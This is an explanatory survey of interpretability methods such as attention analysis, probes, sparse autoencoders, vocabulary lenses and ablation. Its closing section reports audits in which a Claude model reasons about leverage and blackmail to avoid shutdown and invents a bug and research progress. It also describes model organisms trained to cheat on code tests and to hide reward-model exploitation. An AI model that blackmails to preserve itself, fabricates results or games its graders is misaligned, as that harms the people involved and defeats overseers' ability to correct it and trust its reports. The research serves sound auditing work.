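The best-known argument about disturbed attention weights began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Its main models read each text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer averaged these states, and an output layer used the average to predict, for example, whether a film review was positive.

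They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word was deleted. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews but was only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets.

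Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing is the cause. An LSTM's hidden state at one word can contain information from the whole text, but an attention map shows that state's weight as if it applied to the word alone. Interpreting the weight this way is the position reading. The simpler model serves as a control in which this reading is true by construction.

They then kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. The prediction often changed little, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was the same. The exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where shuffling changed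 the prediction considerably for patients who had the disease, probably because a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

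Wiegreffe and Pinter instead retrained the models with attention fixed to be equal for all words. Performance on the two news tasks barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). The models hardly need attention for these tasks, so shuffling the attention weights shows little about whether attention can explain a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the standard model from eight random starting points. On notes from patients without diabetes, the starting point alone changed the attention weights a good deal, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find different weights for those notes.

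Next, they trained a model to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested before the predictions changed.

Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately and trained that network on the same tasks. The table shows the network's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

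| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned, and on three of the four tasks they worked much better than those from the imitating model. The simple network has no access to context, so the weights can help it only if they carry information about the words at those positions. This supports a modest version of the position reading for models with one attention layer.

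Much of what both papers found still holds. Attention often agrees poorly with other measures of importance, and models with different attention can make the same predictions. An attention map is therefore one of several possible accounts of a prediction, though the weights that training produces are not arbitrary. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides want to know which input words matter most to a prediction, which gradients and similar methods are designed to measure. It is also unclear how far the results apply to transformers, whose many layers of attention mix the positions repeatedly.

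### Random labels for probes

Probes need a different control, because a flexible probe can learn a task that has little to do with what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

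"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs. A linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech (97.2% and 97.3%). But the neural network also got 92.8% of random labels right, against 71.2% for the linear probe, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Limiting the network to ten neurons reduced its accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

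The control also changes how the layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Apparently a linear probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and use them to guess the part of speech. Accuracy on random labels is therefore a rough test of whether the vector at a position still identifies its token, alongside the direct recovery tests on BERT.

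Performance on random labels does not measure only what the probe adds, because the hidden states already identify the words, which is most of what the task requires. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that adapts a language model with a prompt reached 74.48% on the random task, although other tests suggested that the method added little of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is also too simple because it gives "love" a single label everywhere, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states, which distinguishes a simple rule from a memorised list without tuning the probe's size.

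Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still rely on a feature that is only correlated with the property.

A good control targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outscored their shuffled-label controls. On a scale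 where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the average margin was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, which position alone can't explain.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one of these parts at random values and trained the rest. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, these versions should score poorly on them.

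The most widely quoted comparison is from causal editing, where a random baseline scored 0.73 and a fully trained SAE scored 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing a few features can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, an edit might change Paris's country to Japan but keep its language as French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing could score about 0.5.

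The baseline that scored 0.73 is only partly random. Its decoder directions start at random and can move during training, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. Each direction can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which puts up to 36% of its squared length outside the starting direction. This is still a tight restriction, since two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional hidden states of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but the SAE can learn a lot within it. The score was 0.57 to 0.62 with a completely fixed decoder and about 0.63 with a fixed encoder, so full training does help with editing.

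Other tests show a similar pattern. The partly random version explained 79% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE and about 60% for the completely fixed versions. In an interpretability test, a language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the partly random one 0.88.

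In the task of finding a single feature that identifies a concept such as sentiment, even an SAE with a completely fixed decoder could match a fully trained one, and both scored 0.70. An SAE with 73,728 features is likely to contain some that correlate with almost any concept by chance. This is a serious problem for studies that search a large dictionary and report the best match, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs find real features.

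The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43% of the features. So an SAE can reconstruct its input quite well even when most of its directions are wrong.

### Controls for a vocabulary readout

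Lenses, like large dictionaries, can produce results that look meaningful by accident, because they score tens of thousands of tokens and usually show only the highest-scoring few. Five controls would cover the main ways this can happen: an untrained model, a random direction, scrambled output vectors, base rates for tokens, and labels chosen before anyone reads the token lists.

An untrained model shows what the method produces without any learned computation. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Heap and colleagues ran this control on SAEs and found that SAEs can "interpret" transformers with random weights. For a lens, a fully random model is a weak control, because its output vectors have no connection with meaning. A more informative control would keep the trained W_E and W_U, randomise only the layers between them and, for a Jacobian lens, recompute the average Jacobian.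 If "Japan" still appeared at "sushi", the link would come from the token vectors, not from anything the layers had computed.

To test the hidden state, researchers can replace it with a random vector of equal length. Related tokens tend to have similar output vectors, so even a random direction may produce a list of tokens with a recognisable theme. A theme counts as evidence only if judges find one more often in real readouts than in random ones. Hidden states from unrelated texts are a stricter control because they also have the general statistics of real hidden states.

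A vector's length usually doesn't affect its logit-lens ranking, because the final normalisation removes it, but length matters a great deal when researchers change a running model. *DV-Lens* (2026) compared its weight edits with random edits of exactly the same size. The chosen edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%, although the study drew only one random edit for each case. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also rescaled vectors to the same size before comparing the effects of the parts of a concept inside and outside the J-space.

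Permuting the rows of W_U assigns every output vector to a random token. The readout keeps the same scores but attaches them to different tokens, so if "spider" had a score of 12, some other token now has it. Any statistic that stays the same after the permutation can't be evidence that the words are meaningful. This applies to how concentrated the scores are and to how long the top token persists from one position to the next, both of which Gurnee and colleagues use to distinguish the early layers from the middle ones. Those statistics may still reflect a change in how the model works. Accuracy at predicting the next token passes this control because it would collapse under the permutation.

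A base rate is how often a word appears when the text gives no reason for it. Reading the top ten tokens at the spider prompt's 11 positions and 25 layers produces 275 lists. If these were random draws from GPT-2's vocabulary, a particular word would appear in at least one list about 5% of the time. Some tokens appear more often than others in real lists, so the true rate could be far higher for a common word. The sentence-copying experiment by Gurnee and colleagues measured such a rate, but only for the top rank.

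The same calculation shows why researchers should choose their labels before reading the lists. A reader who would accept any of 20 words, such as "web", "insect" or "legs", should expect about one match in those 275 random lists. Gurnee and colleagues fixed the intermediate concepts in advance for their comparison of lenses, as Wendler and colleagues did with their translated words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used preset lists of words about testing, together with a control list. It took its range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues' earlier results, so the researchers could not choose the layers that best fitted their labels.

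Even a preregistered test can be interpreted too generously. A comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes one that applied a Jacobian lens to a model that silently follows hints. As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The lens scored 0.591, where 0.5 is chance, and the commenter concluded that it had detected nothing. But the confidence interval, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5, so the lens had probably detected some difference between the prompts that was unrelated to following hints.

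## Interventions: whether changing a token direction changes the output

A hidden state may contain "spider" without the model using it to reach an answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state partway through a run and check whether the output changes. These experiments provide the best evidence that token directions affect the output. They also show that a component can have almost no effect even when a vocabulary readout suggests that it has one.

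### Steering, ablation and the coordinate swap

Every lens gives each token a direction in the residual stream. For a token with vector v, *steering* adds a multiple of v to the hidden state, and *ablation* removes the state's component along v:

`steering: h + αv`

`ablation: h − (h·v / v·v) v`

The *coordinate swap*, which Gurnee and colleagues used in many of their experiments on Claude, exchanges one concept for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the vectors of the two tokens. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts c of the two vectors that together come closest to h. The swap exchanges these amounts and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged:

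`h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)`

Here c = V⁺h, and σ exchanges its two entries.

Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3.6, 0.8). This state is 3 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector, so c = (3, 1). Swapping the coefficients gives 1 times the spider vector plus 3 times the ant vector, or (2.8, 2.4). The table compares the possible edits. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the state.

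| Edit | New state | Score of "spider" | Score of "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Steer towards "ant", α = 2 | (4.8, 2.4) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Ablate "spider" | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Swap at double strength | (2, 4) | 2 | 4.4 |

Because the "ant" and "spider" vectors overlap, steering towards "ant" also raises the score of "spider", and ablating "spider" removes most of the score of "ant". The swap exchanges the two scores because the vectors have equal length. At double strength, the swap leaves −1 times the spider vector in the state, which the model may never produce by itself.

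### Changing the choice a model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. When it chose soccer, swapping the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position made it answer "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories, choosing targets that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

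This success partly follows from the method, because the Jacobian lens selects directions that make the model more likely to say a token, on average over many texts. A better test starts from concept vectors found without the lens. To get each vector, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part, which is a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

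| Vectors used for the swap | Target reaches the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Even the remainder's small effect seems to depend on the J-space. It fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept there.

These percentages come from changes of equal size, so they don't measure how much each part normally contributes. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. Rescaling both to the same length therefore enlarges the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a related experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it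 noticed. The J-space part made Claude report the concept nearly as often as the pure J-lens vector did, while the remainder seldom did so even at several times the strength.

### Changing an unstated step

Naming a chosen item is close to what the J-lens measures by design. Multi-step questions are a harder test because the model never says the concept that the researchers change. In the spider prompt, for example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated concept for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

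Gurnee and colleagues also derived vectors for these concepts independently of the J-lens. For each concept, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder produced the intended change in 28% of trials, or 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

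They conclude that the remainder works mainly through the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed both blocks this route and keeps the original concept in the J-space at every later layer, where it can continue to support the original answer. Setting the coordinates to a neutral value instead would show how much of the fall from 28% to 6% comes from keeping the original concept there.

A different set of prompts tested whether the same swap works for several questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number-word swaps did. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present along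 its J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens' vectors.

Results also vary between models. Wang and Reid repeated eleven kinds of experiment from the Claude study on three other models, and a different set of them worked on each model.

### Is "France" already part of "Paris"?

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model works through a middle step. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* considers two other explanations, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is".

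Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction could change the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing" even if the model doesn't use France to look up Paris. One possible explanation is that the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then infer "French" from "champagne" and "capital" from the question, and add the two. Swapping "France" for "China" would turn the sum into "Beijing". The other is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are merely similar, so swapping the countries is a weaker way of swapping the capitals.

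Under either explanation, swapping the countries should take effect at about the same depth as swapping the answers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model typically uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. But the comparison covers only trials in which the swap worked, and because the 17% is a median, similarity could still explain the results for some questions. The review suggests that this happened in its Qwen replication, where swapping the answer always worked better.

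An arithmetic test gives more decisive evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and replaced each intermediate result, 21 and 42, in turn with 63. Replacing 42 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 worked only by resembling the vector of some answer, the model should have favoured the same answer both times. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

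The review also presents an example from poetry as persuasive. Claude had planned to end a line with "fight", and replacing the planned word with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model seems to have chosen the earlier word to suit the planned rhyme. However, "morning" and "light" often occur together, so an association between them could produce the same change.

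### What token directions leave out

The same swap can change how a model uses a piece of information in one task but not in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one across the tokens of the question that followed. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were similar across eight passages.

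"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in all of these tasks. A correct readout can therefore identify information the model is using without showing the form in which the model uses it for the task.

To see what depends on the J-space more generally, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and removed the hidden state's component along each one, over a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for tokens that the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising, trivia and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, which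 fits the idea that the J-space holds steps the model has not written down.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks the model could still do as more automatic. The answer format may also matter. Most of those tasks ask for a choice among a few options or a phrase copied from the text, whereas most of the tasks on which the model did worse require free writing, which may be more sensitive to damage of any kind.

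A control that removes random directions only partly addresses this concern. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the directions a model uses, so an equally large random edit does less damage. It recommends adjusting the random edit until it changes the output probabilities as much as the real one does. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) comes closer to this standard in a small experiment on the model Minerva-7B. Erasing the direction of a false answer's token corrected 11 answers, but made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases. Erasing a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true answer's direction corrected none, even though erasing the true answer's direction disturbed the output just as much.

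Removing a token's direction can make the model more likely to say the token. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a sentence implied a country, such as France, and the instruction was to name a different one. Ablating the implied country's J-lens vector in the earlier layers of the J-lens's useful range made Claude name that country about five times as often. In later layers, the same ablation made Claude less likely to name it. Apparently the model needs an early record of the concept to avoid it, so these directions do more than make the model say a word.

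Token directions therefore matter for what Claude reports and for reasoning through unstated steps, but they describe only a small part of its hidden states. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in those states beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Variance doesn't measure information, and a few very large entries can dominate it, but the Spanish experiment shows that the model also uses information outside the J-space part.

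### Comparing the lenses' directions

On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens vector of the unstated concept changed Claude's output probabilities about twice as much, by KL divergence, as ablating its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Swapping along J-lens vectors also produced the intended answer substantially more often on all three Claude models.

The swaps are better evidence than the ablations, because a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular answer, which a general disturbance would rarely do. The Jacobian lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output, so ablating almost any J-lens vector might cause a large change. Ablating the vectors of unrelated tokens would show how much of the effect is specific to the concept.

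The template lens, which uses average hidden states instead of derivatives and resembles a regression, also finds directions that change the output. In swaps of one-token concepts, it did about as well as the J-lens, slightly better on one set of questions and slightly worse on another. It also handles longer names. Swapping its "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" vectors changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not.

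Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens with a method they call *causal basis extraction*. It measures how much a function f, such as the lens, depends on a direction v:

`influence of v = average of KL( f(h) || f(h with v erased) )`

Erasing a direction means setting the hidden state's component along it to that component's average over the dataset. The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The same directions were then erased from the model's own hidden states, and the run was allowed to continue.

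At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. Even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model also uses some information that the lens does not.

The researchers also tested on Pythia-160M whether changing a hidden state changes the lens's readout and the model's output in the same way. They replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions at a layer with those from another text. The two changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

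Neither test can detect a lens that skips ahead and decodes "red" as "Mars", because erasing that direction would lower the score of "Mars" in both the readout and the final output.

### Heads that erase earlier output

Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a single component's output by W_U, can mislead in a different way. It assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that this is false for an attention head in the first layer of GELU-4L, a four-layer model.

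They measured how much of the head's output b was present in the stream a at each stage:

`share of b in a = (a · b) / ‖b‖²`

The share was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there until the attention step of the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote vectors pointing against the first head's output, and together they cancelled about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from these six heads, the share after the same step was 0.91, so the heads were reading that output and removing it.

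Direct logit attribution counts the first head's output and its removal by later heads as separate contributions. In samples of training text, the later heads cancelled an average of 61% of the logit difference attributed to the first head.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts to exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been responding to the cupboard. Other high-scoring heads lost most of their credit in the same test.

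They studied a single head in a very small model and chose words that matched the head's usual output, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. A constant push towards "bottom" could also have a small real effect, since the later heads don't cancel all of it. But the example shows that an exact calculation of a component's direct contribution can badly mislead us about how the component affects the prediction.

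### When later layers compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of how much each layer of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model contributes to recalling facts. The *direct effect* is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, calculated with W_U. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

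For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In the main example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain why the later layers compensated.

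*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for the loss of individual attention heads in several models, on both ordinary text and factual prompts. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, and it varied from head to head. Part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to "repair" a model after an ablation follow the same rule all the time, rather than switching on as backups when something breaks. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later one responds to that signal by subtracting 1. Removing the first component's signal lowers the logit by only 2, because the subtraction stops as well. The later component's contribution rises from −1 to 0, which looks like repair, although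 its rule has not changed.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the correct verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons with a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is the average for the true and false statements, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite statement. The contribution E of a later neuron or other direction should then follow a straight line:

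`E(λ) = own + γλ`

Here "own" is the part of the later direction's contribution that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons. If γ is negative, the direction opposes the signal and appears to compensate when the signal disappears. A component that switched on only after damage would give a bent line rather than a straight one. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation in each model.

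This is good evidence against a backup that switches on, at least for this task. Ahmad and colleagues also propose a single explanation for self-repair in general. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test fit this explanation, but they did not test it on the Chinchilla layers.

They had chosen directions that put words for truth or falsehood near the top or bottom of the list when projected onto the vocabulary, yet many of these directions had no effect on the verdict in a normal run or worked against the correct verdict. A readable projection shows which tokens a direction can promote, but not whether the direction helps the model reach its answer.

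Wang and Reid found a different kind of recovery in models that run through the same layers several times. When they edited the hidden state only in the second pass, later passes recomputed the content from the original text and partly restored the original answer.

### Large edits and the model's usual route

Setting a component to zero to remove its signal can be a large and misleading edit. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero makes every statement look more false than any real statement does. For a true statement, this moves the neuron twice as far as changing the statement to a false one would, a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses stopped following a straight line at doses beyond −1, so experiments with very large edits may provide little evidence about normal runs.

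Replacing a component with its value on another text, as McGrath and colleagues did, keeps that component within its normal range, but the hidden state as a whole may still be unusual. For example, after a swap from "spider" to "ant", the rest of the state still reflects a prompt about an animal that spins webs.

According to the review, ablating a J-lens vector removes only part of a concept because the vector is an approximation. Researchers may subtract more than the full component to compensate, but this also amplifies any errors in the vector.

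Even a clean, moderate swap shows only that changing a direction is enough to change the answer. The model might normally rely on another representation of the same concept, particularly if the experiment enlarges the direction beyond its natural size. Ablating the direction seems to be the natural way to check, but later layers can compensate, so the answer can stay the same even if the model normally uses that direction.

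The layers at which an edit works can help show whether it changes an intermediate step or merely pushes the output towards a new answer. For the arithmetic prompt, Gurnee and colleagues also edited hidden states without using the lens. They took the average state over many prompts where the first step gave a different number, subtracted the average for prompts where it gave 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. On a depth scale of 0 to 100, the edit changed the answer at around layer 71 but had no effect in earlier or later layers. The same edit for 42 worked at around layer 79, and for the final answer only in the last few layers. These depths matched where the J-lens first showed each number. If the edit for 21 had merely pushed the output towards a new answer, it would probably have kept working in later layers. It stopped working, as one would expect if the model had already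 used the number.

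## Tests on models with hidden behaviour

An auditor who suspects that a model has an undisclosed aim doesn't know which words to look for, whereas a researcher testing a lens on arithmetic knows in advance which numbers it should list. To find out whether token readouts would help the auditor, researchers apply them to models known to have a property that isn't stated in their output. They often build such a model on purpose and call it a model organism. A useful readout should reveal the property better than simpler methods such as reading the model's text, training a probe or using the logit lens.

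### Words that appeared in audits of Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". Emails about an affair and a shutdown could bring up "leverage" and "threat" by association alone. "Fake" is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the model had recognised a test.

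To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers took 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark" from the lens's lists on these prompts and ablated their directions. Over 180 runs, the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning 71% of the time before the ablation and 3% after. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that the ablation makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and that a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may then act differently. The effect could therefore come from the written reasoning rather than from silent recognition. The 71% figure also means that anyone reading the reasoning would usually have learned, without a lens, that the model suspected a test.

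The lens did better in a case involving Opus 4.5. The model had chosen to search for news about interpretability research, and an auditing program returned invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress instead. Within the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. According to the review, this explanation would not have been obvious on a first reading.

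The other four cases come from an audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. The researchers read these lists by hand at positions they chose, and the cases alone don't show how often "panic" appears when the model is working honestly.

The review therefore presents the J-lens mainly as a tool for generating hypotheses. According to the review, the lens will probably miss important things and produce many false positives, either because the method errs or because people misread the lists.

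Gurnee and colleagues also gave the readouts to an AI agent, which had to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. An AI judge graded each assessment out of 10. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the J-lens as with Natural Language Autoencoders, which describe hidden states in sentences. With the J-lens, it did much worse on a transcript about reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and on one in which the model unexpectedly replied in Russian (6.0 against 9.9). The answer key came from earlier work with the autoencoders, which gave them an advantage. All versions of the agent had some readout tool, so we can't tell how well it would have done from the transcripts alone.

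### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tested two model organisms, this time counting words from fixed lists. One had learned to cheat on the tests that graded its code, through training on synthetic documents and then reinforcement learning. The cheating had led to broader misbehaviour, which later safety training removed from chats but not from longer coding tasks.

The researchers compared three stages of this model's training with a clean model on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They made each response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the lens's top ten. These words were common at all three stages but almost absent in the clean model.

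The words were already common once the model had read the documents, before it had practised cheating, so they may then reflect what the documents were about rather than an intention to deceive. But the count rose with reinforcement learning and fell with safety training, and the words didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding. The readout therefore seems to follow the behaviour to some extent. According to the review, this result is not especially impressive, because this kind of misalignment probably has a prominent direction of its own that other methods could find easily.

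The second organism believed that reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Training had taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the organism's responses, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model, or when the logit lens was applied to the misaligned organism at the same positions.

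This is good evidence that the J-lens can reveal something the logit lens doesn't. However, the researchers already knew to count "reward" and "bias". An auditor would have had to pick those words out from "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which appeared alongside them in the examples.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has the model from before its fine-tuning can look for differences between the two versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states:

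`δ_j = average over texts of ( h_finetuned,j − h_base,j )`

The Activation Difference Lens decodes δ_j into tokens both with the logit lens and by inserting it into another prompt, as in Patchscopes. It also adds a multiple of δ_j to the fine-tuned model's hidden states and collects the text the model then generates. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, the decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated to cats.

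The researchers tested 33 models with hidden behaviour, most of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give dangerous advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and steered text and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. A second agent had no access to hidden states but could send 50 prompts. A grader that knew what each model had been trained to do scored both agents' answers from 1 to 5.

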